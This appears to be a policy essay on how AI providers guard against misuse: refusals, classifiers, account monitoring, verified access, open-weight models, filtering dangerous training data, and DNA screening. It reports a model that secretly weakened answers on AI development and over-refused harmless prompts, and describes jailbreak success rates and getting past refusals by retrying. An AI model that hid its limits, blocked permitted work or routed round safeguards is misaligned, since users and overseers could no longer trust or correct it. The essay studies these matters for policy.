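The first safeguard is in the model itself, which its developer trains to refuse some requests. Amodei says that the principles Anthropic trains Claude on include a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. The model's response depends on the whole conversation, so the pharmacologist can explain what she is doing, but a poisoner can give the same explanation. Amodei also concedes that jailbreaks exist for every model.

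Providers therefore add classifiers, smaller models that judge whether a request or an answer is dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model that it considered safe enough for the public. Classifiers checked each prompt before Fable 5 received it, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If a classifier flagged the prompt, a weaker Claude model answered instead or the user got a refusal.

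To build a classifier, Anthropic writes rules about what to block and what to allow, produces training examples from those rules, trains the classifier on them and tests the result. Outside experts comment on the rules, but the company decides. The pharmacologist's explanation would not help her, because Anthropic sends requests about toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model even when the purpose is legitimate.

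Some misuse can be detected only by comparing many conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days when it released Fable 5 because the most sophisticated misuse can extend over several sessions and accounts. Automated systems search the stored activity, and by default a person reviews what they flag. If the provider concludes that someone is misusing the model, it can close the account and in some cases may also tell the police.

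| Step | What goes in | Who sets the rule | Who sees the data | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusal | The conversation | The developer | Nobody has to look | Explain or rephrase |
| Classifier | Each request or answer | The provider | Nobody has to look | Send feedback or apply for verified access |
| Account review | Weeks of stored activity | The provider | Automated systems and some staff | Very little, since the user may not know about it |
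| Suspension | Flags and other evidence | The provider | The staff who decide | Ask the provider to reconsider |
| Tiered access | Identity papers and a description of the work | The provider, sometimes with a government | The provider | Apply again |

The same company usually makes the rule, enforces it and hears any complaint about it.

### How well classifiers work

In early 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against one with classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to the cost of running it. Anthropic has since made them cheaper and more precise. In January 2026 it said a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Amodei puts the cost of the classifiers at close to 5% of total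 running costs for some models.

A 4.4% failure rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.956^50, or about 89%. Real attempts aren't independent, and one forbidden answer is far from enough to build a weapon. But because repeated attempts can raise the chance of success, providers also monitor accounts, and they have good reason to look more closely at someone who has triggered a classifier dozens of times.

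Anthropic hired two outside organisations to attack the computer-security safeguards of Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and the testing company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Neither they nor Anthropic found a jailbreak of "critical" severity, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This is some evidence that the safeguards are hard to defeat, but testers have limited time, and the result does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. The tests also covered computer attacks and not biology, where one success could matter far more.

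Classifiers protect the public, but the provider pays for them. A company that spends $1 billion a year running its models could save $50 million by switching off classifiers that account for 5% of that cost. Some companies have never used classifiers, and when Amodei wrote in January 2026, nothing required the others to keep theirs. He worries that competition will push companies to drop them one after another, even if they would all prefer that everyone kept them.

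Dangerous users are so rare that even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless people. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 of a billion users want to kill on a mass scale. Suppose a classifier flags 99% of those 1,000 at some point, and only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is dangerous. That may be tolerable if the only consequence is an answer from a weaker model, but a provider needs more evidence before it does anything harsher, such as closing accounts.

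### The complaints about Fable 5

Fable 5's classifiers covered computer security, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, and at first they blocked far more than they needed to. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported refusals of harmless messages. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" counted as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Blocking even a small percentage of sessions affects many people when a model has millions of users.

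Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. It believed the model could give a malicious person help they could not find elsewhere, and building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. So it blocked a wide safety margin of requests that were very probably harmless, and accepted that this would frustrate biologists. That was a defensible choice for a new model, because people who only wanted help with code or a contract got access sooner, and biologists could still use older models.

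In August Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the biology classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the changes cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches dangerous requests, most of the requests originally blocked were ones Anthropic now considers safe to answer, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results. The 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests either version missed, though Anthropic says it checked that the new one still generally flags them. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

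In September, Anthropic made a similar concession to security researchers by letting its public model look for flaws in software, though it still blocked the writing of exploits. Anthropic expected users of its programming tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security safeguards. Part of the expected drop came from this rule change rather than from better judgement by the classifier.

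*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days. A safeguard against misuse can therefore make the public more dependent on the provider's claims about its own product.

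### Access for people who prove who they are

Anthropic and OpenAI try to reduce wrongful refusals through tiered access, which gives verified users abilities the public doesn't get. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted users (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the terms).

Anthropic has three tiers for computer security, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail:

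- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply with a passport or other government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people, and they must carry out background checks. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
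- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 people per organisation. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no deadline.

Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards.

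OpenAI also checks government ID for its security programme and allows only defensive and authorised work. It has a separate tier for government missions. According to SecurityBrief, an expansion of the programme was meant to reach thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. That is a lot of people to vet, but far fewer than Anthropic thinks will need such tools.

The rules are stricter for biology. Only organisations can use the programme described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity and their authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit its mission. The organisation also needs a way to report misconduct, controls against malicious insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours. Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology,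 requires a separate application. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its own programme for life scientists, which had enrolled only its first participants by September 2026.

In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers." The program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. The pharmacologist has a reasonable chance of getting help this way if she works for a university or a drug company, but probably not if she has retired or works in a community laboratory with no compliance staff.

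Access can depend on nationality as well as employment. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad. OpenAI's security terms forbid helping sanctioned entities. On 12 June 2026, a White House directive barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. A German hospital that relied on one of these models would have lost access to it through no fault of its own.

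Verification works well for some people. One security researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), had a request blocked in the morning and got approval the same afternoon. A few hours' delay is a minor burden on planned research but would be more serious during an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares such programmes to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who holds an account. The comparison is helpful, but legislation imposes those duties on banks, whereas AI companies have mostly written their own admission rules, so a rejected applicant has no statute to cite.

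Identity checks are a serious obstacle to the lone novice in Amodei's argument, who has no laboratory, employer or professional record, but they would have done much less to stop an insider like Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. A check on location might have excluded the five scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed in 2026, but an institution that does weapons research can vouch for its staff as easily as any other. What trained people do after being given access is probably better evidence than their credentials, so tiered access depends on continued monitoring.

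Some people can also benefit from a restricted model without getting access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into security tools that defenders already use. Under the current rules, a company can apply to sell a defensive product based on Claude if its customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Such a product could make a hospital safer, but it would not give the hospital a capable agent of its own.

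### What has to be central

A trained refusal or a classifier checks one conversation at a time, so in principle it could run on the user's own device, and no company would need to see the conversation. But people can alter software on computers they control, so a malicious user could remove the safeguard. Hosting prevents this by running the safeguard on someone else's computer. Whoever operates that computer doesn't have to choose what to block. A classifier starts from written rules, so a legislature or a standards body could write them and the provider could train the classifier to follow them.

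Account review needs a central operator more than the other steps do, because someone has to compare activity across sessions and accounts. But several parties can share the work. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can keep its records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the business, whose staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees don't have to read anything. OpenAI introduced a similar policy about a month earlier, according to The Stack.

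This arrangement shows that a provider can detect misuse without holding everyone's conversations, but it suits a bank much better than a private person. A bank can investigate a suspicious employee because the two have different interests. A private person who receives the warnings about their own account would only learn that the system had flagged their activity. Individuals would need an independent reviewer, such as a public body or a cooperative that they trust. People from more than 100 customers shaped Anthropic's system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers, which helps explain why the privacy protections fit large buyers best.

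Other bodies could do most of the identity checking. Anthropic already relies on outside certificates and registers when it assesses security firms, and a university or a professional association could confirm that someone is a virologist without telling the provider anything else. Only the operator can suspend access to a hosted model, but an independent panel could decide when to do it or hear appeals afterwards.

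Blocking a few subjects gives a provider fairly little power over most people. Someone whose agent refuses to design a toxin can still use it to challenge an eviction or organise a protest. The tools that enforce the block give the provider much more power, because it could use the same classifiers, stored records and account controls to restrict any topic, give some people worse answers than others, or find out who had been asking about a politician. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes hosted AI as something companies only "temporarily let you use".

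Fable 5 provided an example within days of its release. Anthropic had limited how much the model would help people develop advanced AI models, without telling them when the limit applied. Open-source researchers objected, as did AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Whatever the reason for the restriction, hiding it was worse than refusing openly. A user who gets a refusal can complain, apply for access or go elsewhere, while one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may think the agent has done its best. An agent that secretly holds back also protects its user poorly against domination, since the user can't know when to stop relying on it.

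Publicity corrected this mistake quickly, but only because people noticed. Visible blocks and a published list of forbidden subjects would make such abuses easier to detect, though they would not prevent a provider from changing the list. Dissatisfied users' ability to switch to a competitor is the stronger check at present. But switching also weakens the safeguards, as when the platform developer in the chikungunya case turned to more permissive models.

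## Agents that people run themselves

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models stayed offline for nearly three weeks after the US government's order of June 2026. Anyone who relied on them had to wait or switch to something else. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer would have been unaffected.

This independence makes open weights attractive to people who fear domination. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, pay only for computing power and depend on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. A journalist investigating an AI company could use an agent built on such a model without the company reading her requests or closing her account.

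A poisoner gets the same independence, because no provider can check the requests or close the account. Users can sometimes overcome a model's refusals without retraining it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times. If a developer discovers after release that its model can help someone make a weapon, it can't recall the copies.

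Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, they would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people would have to rent computers or use a smaller model. Renting makes them depend on another company, but they can switch companies without losing their agent. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

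### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public hosted model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared only hacking ability.

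| Ability | Source | Open-weight models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 months |
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo (US) | 6 months |
| General, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |

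Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap to those private models matters most for the balance of power between citizens and AI companies, and it is probably longer than the table suggests.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). On 41 problems about exploiting a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 problems. However, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts.

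The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as a possible explanation. If a hosted model refuses to write exploits, a developer who trains on its answers gets few examples of that skill, so safeguards on hosted models might also make open-weight models less dangerous. But a developer can teach the skill in other ways. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 54% on the same browser problems, up from 24% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier, though Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%.

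GLM-5.3 is already useful for real attacks. Epoch AI's researchers gave it Firefox security fixes that developers had published in the browser's code but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use a patch to build an exploit before most people have a chance to install the patch.

Less is public about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading hosted models on biological and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches the general score of Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1, released the same month as Fable 5.1, as possibly able to help people with basic training make a known weapon. We can't tell from a general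 score whether Kimi is equally good at biology, but someone should test this because anyone can download it.

### What the makers publish

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and did not answer journalists' questions about it. Much of what the public knows about the model's dangers comes from outsiders. CAISI (2026), for example, found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and would help develop exploits.

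Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company published the model's hacking scores and planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it. This gave defenders a short head start, but Anthropic says maintainers take about two weeks to patch a serious flaw, so many users would still have been waiting for the patch when the weights came out. The article also says that Z.ai wanted a model that was good at finding flaws and did not intend such a large gain in exploiting them. Developers can therefore create a dangerous ability by accident, which is a good reason to test models before release.

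### The risk that hosted safeguards leave

Suppose that safeguards stop a share *b* of the attempts people make with hosted agents, and that a share *u* of attackers can use an unguarded agent instead. Nothing stops the attackers with unguarded agents, and a share 1 − *b* of the others get through. As a fraction of the risk without any safeguards, the remaining risk is

*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *b*)

If *b* is 0.95 and *u* is 0.3, this comes to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, so about a third of the risk remains. Other values give:

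| Attackers with an unguarded agent | Safeguards stop 50% | Safeguards stop 95% | Safeguards stop 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 55% | 15% | 10% |
| 30% | 65% | 34% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 81% | 80% |

When 30% of attackers have an unguarded agent, making the safeguards on hosted agents almost perfect lowers the risk by only a few more percentage points. Reducing that 30% to 10% would lower it far more. So strict control of hosted agents does little to reduce risk unless open-weight agents are limited or much weaker. If they are neither, even a provider that read every conversation could not reduce the risk below *u*.

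Nobody knows what *u* is. Britain's NCSC has found attackers using cheap open-weight models, so *u* isn't zero for computer crime. For biology it could be small, since a disturbed loner may simply use the most popular app. But *u* should weight attackers by how dangerous they are, and those who can set up their own model are probably more capable than average. It may also rise in response to the safeguards. If half the attackers whom a hosted agent turned away switched to an open-weight one and did equally well with it, two thirds of the original risk would remain instead of one third.

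The formula also assumes that unguarded agents are as good as hosted ones. Let *q* be an attacker's chance of success with an open-weight agent, divided by the chance with the best hosted agent without safeguards. The remaining risk is then *uq* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *b*). If *q* is 0.2 and the other values are as before, less than a tenth of the risk remains. Because open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, safeguards on hosted models are much more valuable, but only for the newest abilities and for some months. Once a free model can do something well, refusing to help with it mostly inconveniences honest users.

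AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Scott Alexander puts it at about six months in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, and he expects hosted AI to help people use that time to prepare for what open models will soon be able to do. A few months could be enough to fix a browser, but is much less likely to be enough to develop, make and distribute a vaccine.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

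Developers could lower *q* by ensuring that an open-weight model never learns the most dangerous material. Ordinary refusal training mostly teaches a model not to use what it knows, so an attacker only has to undo a shallow change in its behaviour. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to supply it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They first searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document with two or more such terms, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents, and those it classed as harmless were put back. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

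The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. Earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred rounds of retraining. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 rounds and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the text of a few thousand books.

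This is a real obstacle for a novice, but one skilled person who got past it could post the retrained model for everyone else. The test also did not measure whether the models could help somebody in a laboratory, because it used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. GLM-5.3 is about a hundred times as large as these models, and a larger model might use the rest of its biology knowledge to work out some of what its developer removed.

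A more immediate problem is that agents can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people who don't know what to look for. It is also less promising for computer security, because writing an exploit draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

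Filtering also limits honest users. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a vaccine laboratory gets a model with the same gaps in knowledge as everyone else's. Training a separate model for the laboratory would be prohibitively expensive.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic propose a way around this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). For each sensitive subject, they add a small module of extra parameters to every layer of a model. When the model trains on virology, for example, it uses both its general parameters and the virology module, but the training mostly changes the module. The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject.

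Researchers tested this method on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and teaching the model the subject afterwards was about as hard in both cases. One training run replaced five separate ones. The method worked better than filtering when half of the training text had no topic labels, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet accurately.

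The largest model Roland and colleagues tested had only 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. Larger models lost more knowledge of the sensitive subject, compared with unrestricted models of the same size, but they still knew more about it than smaller models did. The researchers also haven't yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, which any agent must do.

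If the method works at full size, a developer could publish the general model and keep the virology module on its own computers for vetted laboratories. It would have to guard the module well, because a thief who copied it could undo the restriction. Ordinary users would own a capable agent that nobody could monitor, and the developer could not extend the restriction to other subjects in copies they already had. Someone would still decide what to leave out, but this control would be much narrower than a provider's control over a hosted agent, because they would decide only once for each model and outsiders could test the result.

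### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes how this alarmed Silicon Valley while the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. It had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

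The signatories argue that open weights prevent the gains from AI from ending up "in a few hands" and free customers from depending on one provider. They concede that developers lose control of weights they release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find and fix problems that a closed company might miss. They also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure, since attackers can break into them too.

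Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* makes the political argument more directly. He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to a "permissioned frontier" in which a handful of companies decide who may do advanced research. He proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons instead. He admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, so it would only reduce their advantage.

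Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He asked for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt from the testing.

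Amodei disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The signatories' examples come mainly from software, where defenders can send everyone a patch, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July attack supports their argument in that area. Amodei has the better argument on biology. The signatories' point about dependence on a few companies still stands, and Amodei agrees that open weights give customers more control.

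Both sides stand to gain from their positions. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Meta and Mistral have released open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks that had made Anthropic rich. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Google and OpenAI have the same interest in closed models, but they signed the letter after first holding back. Signing did not oblige them to release anything.

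The main disagreement is about what should happen when an open-weight model fails a test. The provider of a hosted model can add classifiers and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to remove the dangerous ability or withhold the weights. A rule that treats both kinds of model equally could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open ones. Alexander notes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic's statement left readers to work out what would follow.

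Amodei also says testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons because they endanger China too. Without China's cooperation, an American testing rule could stop Amazon from releasing the next Ergo while people everywhere could still download the more capable Kimi.

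## Restricting materials and strengthening defences instead of agents

Governments could restrict the materials an attacker needs and protect whatever an attack would harm, instead of restricting agents. European law already takes this approach to homemade explosives. It limits which chemicals shops may sell to the public and makes sellers report suspicious purchases, but it doesn't restrict who may read a chemistry textbook. In software, this approach mostly means finding and patching flaws. In biology, it means checking who buys certain materials, above all synthetic DNA, and being ready to stop an epidemic.

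### What happens to a DNA order

Biologists routinely buy DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. The supplier makes the DNA and posts it. A supplier that screens its orders first uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and confirms that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, staff can ask about the work before deciding whether to fill the order. A virologist with a good reason to order part of a flu virus can still get it.

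Screening works equally well whichever agent helped the customer. In the earlier example, where 30% of attackers had an unguarded agent, about a third of the risk remained despite good safeguards on hosted agents. If all the remaining attackers had to buy DNA, and screening stopped 70% of them, only a tenth of the risk would remain. Real screening would achieve less, because some attacks need no synthetic DNA. For example, an insider may already work with the pathogen, as Bruce Ivins did.

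DNA suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, later tested suppliers' checks with the FBI's approval. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that his team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers, and that 36 shipped the DNA. The test reflects suppliers' practices as of October 2023, according to a summary from UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre.

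The experiment measured only how careful suppliers were. A buyer would still have to turn the fragments into a working virus, and Esvelt says the 1918 strain may or may not be able to cause a pandemic today. The result was still very bad, and a lack of screening can't fully explain it. Experts estimate that only about 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), yet 95% of the suppliers in the test shipped the fragments. Many of the existing checks were therefore probably too weak.

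*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that address both problems. Their organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, and the industry barely met both targets, about 28% of suppliers could still miss a dangerous order. That would be a great improvement on 36 out of 38, but there would still be reason to worry about what agents can teach.

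### What the law requires

No American law requires every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Since 2024 the government has set conditions for the scientists it funds, and on 5 November 2026 the White House replaced those conditions with stricter ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, explains the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. Flagged orders will be reported to the FBI or another federal authority. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.

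A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. But someone who pays with their own savings has no such funding to lose. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, though those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. The policy also doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and a future president could revise it.

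Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that the rules apply only in the United States and don't cover benchtop machines already in use. The bioengineer Drew Endy worries that NIST may not have the money to do its part. Both comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by the journal *Science*.

Britain has had screening guidance since October 2024, which the UK government describes as voluntary. In August 2026, ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would impose screening and reporting duties across the EU (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). Some countries may not need their own laws, though. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests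 that if the United States made screening a condition of selling to Americans, foreign suppliers would have a commercial reason to adopt it.

A bill that would cover the whole American market has been before the Senate since January 2026. On 4 June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory that session. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists all the signatories, who also included executives of companies that make DNA. They called the evidence on how much AI currently adds to biological danger "genuinely mixed" but argued that screening makes sense on any view of AI. The records would let investigators trace a dangerous order that got past screening.

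Some signatories had an interest in the outcome. A DNA company that already screens would like its competitors to bear the same cost, and an AI company may be glad for another industry to share the burden. But Esvelt and several sceptics of restricting AI models also signed, so self-interest is a poor explanation for the whole list. Despite this support, Congress had not acted by mid-November, when NTI was hoping for a law early in the next Congress.

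### Slowing an epidemic

If prevention fails, the next defence is to detect the disease early. Most wastewater monitoring looks for pathogens already on a list. A newer method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could reveal a virus nobody was looking for. Results take days or weeks, and the virus shows up only once enough people are infected. If cases double every five days, starting the response two weeks sooner means dealing with about a seventh as many cases. The United States has had a national wastewater programme since 2020, but metagenomic monitoring is much less common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's biosecurity system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats".

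Vaccines give longer-lasting protection but arrive later. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days, but trials and manufacturing took much longer. Britain authorised its first COVID vaccine that December, and it took nearly two years from the sequence's publication for half the world's population to receive a dose. Since 2021, an international effort has aimed to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that could be too slow, because if cases doubled every five days and nothing else slowed the spread, a single case would become about a million in 100 days. Governments also haven't consistently moved towards faster vaccines. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the quickest type to redesign.

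Protective equipment works immediately if people already have it. A well-fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of fine particles, and reusable rubber respirators can last for months. Many hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020 because countries had stockpiled too few, and most households still don't own a good respirator.

Clean indoor air can reduce infections before anyone knows there is an outbreak. Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate them. Far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that penetrates skin and eyes much less than ordinary germicidal light, may be safe in occupied rooms. Companies sell far-UVC lamps, but few buildings have them. American engineers published a standard for reducing airborne infection in buildings in 2023, but it is voluntary unless a local code adopts it.

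These measures can stop an outbreak without being perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than two thirds of those infections. Suppose clean air halves transmission and respirators halve it again. Each person then infects 0.75 others, and an outbreak that starts with one case reaches four cases on average. The two measures would have to work independently and cover homes as well as offices, which would be hard to achieve. But neither requires knowing which virus is spreading.

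### The argument for adaptation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general case for this approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful, since a persuasive email, for example, might be for marketing or for fraud. They would put most defences where an attack does its damage, such as the filter on the victim's email. They also argue that trying to restrict AI to a few people or organisations creates single points of failure, and they prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Kapoor was one of the sceptics who signed the letter on DNA screening, which fits this view.

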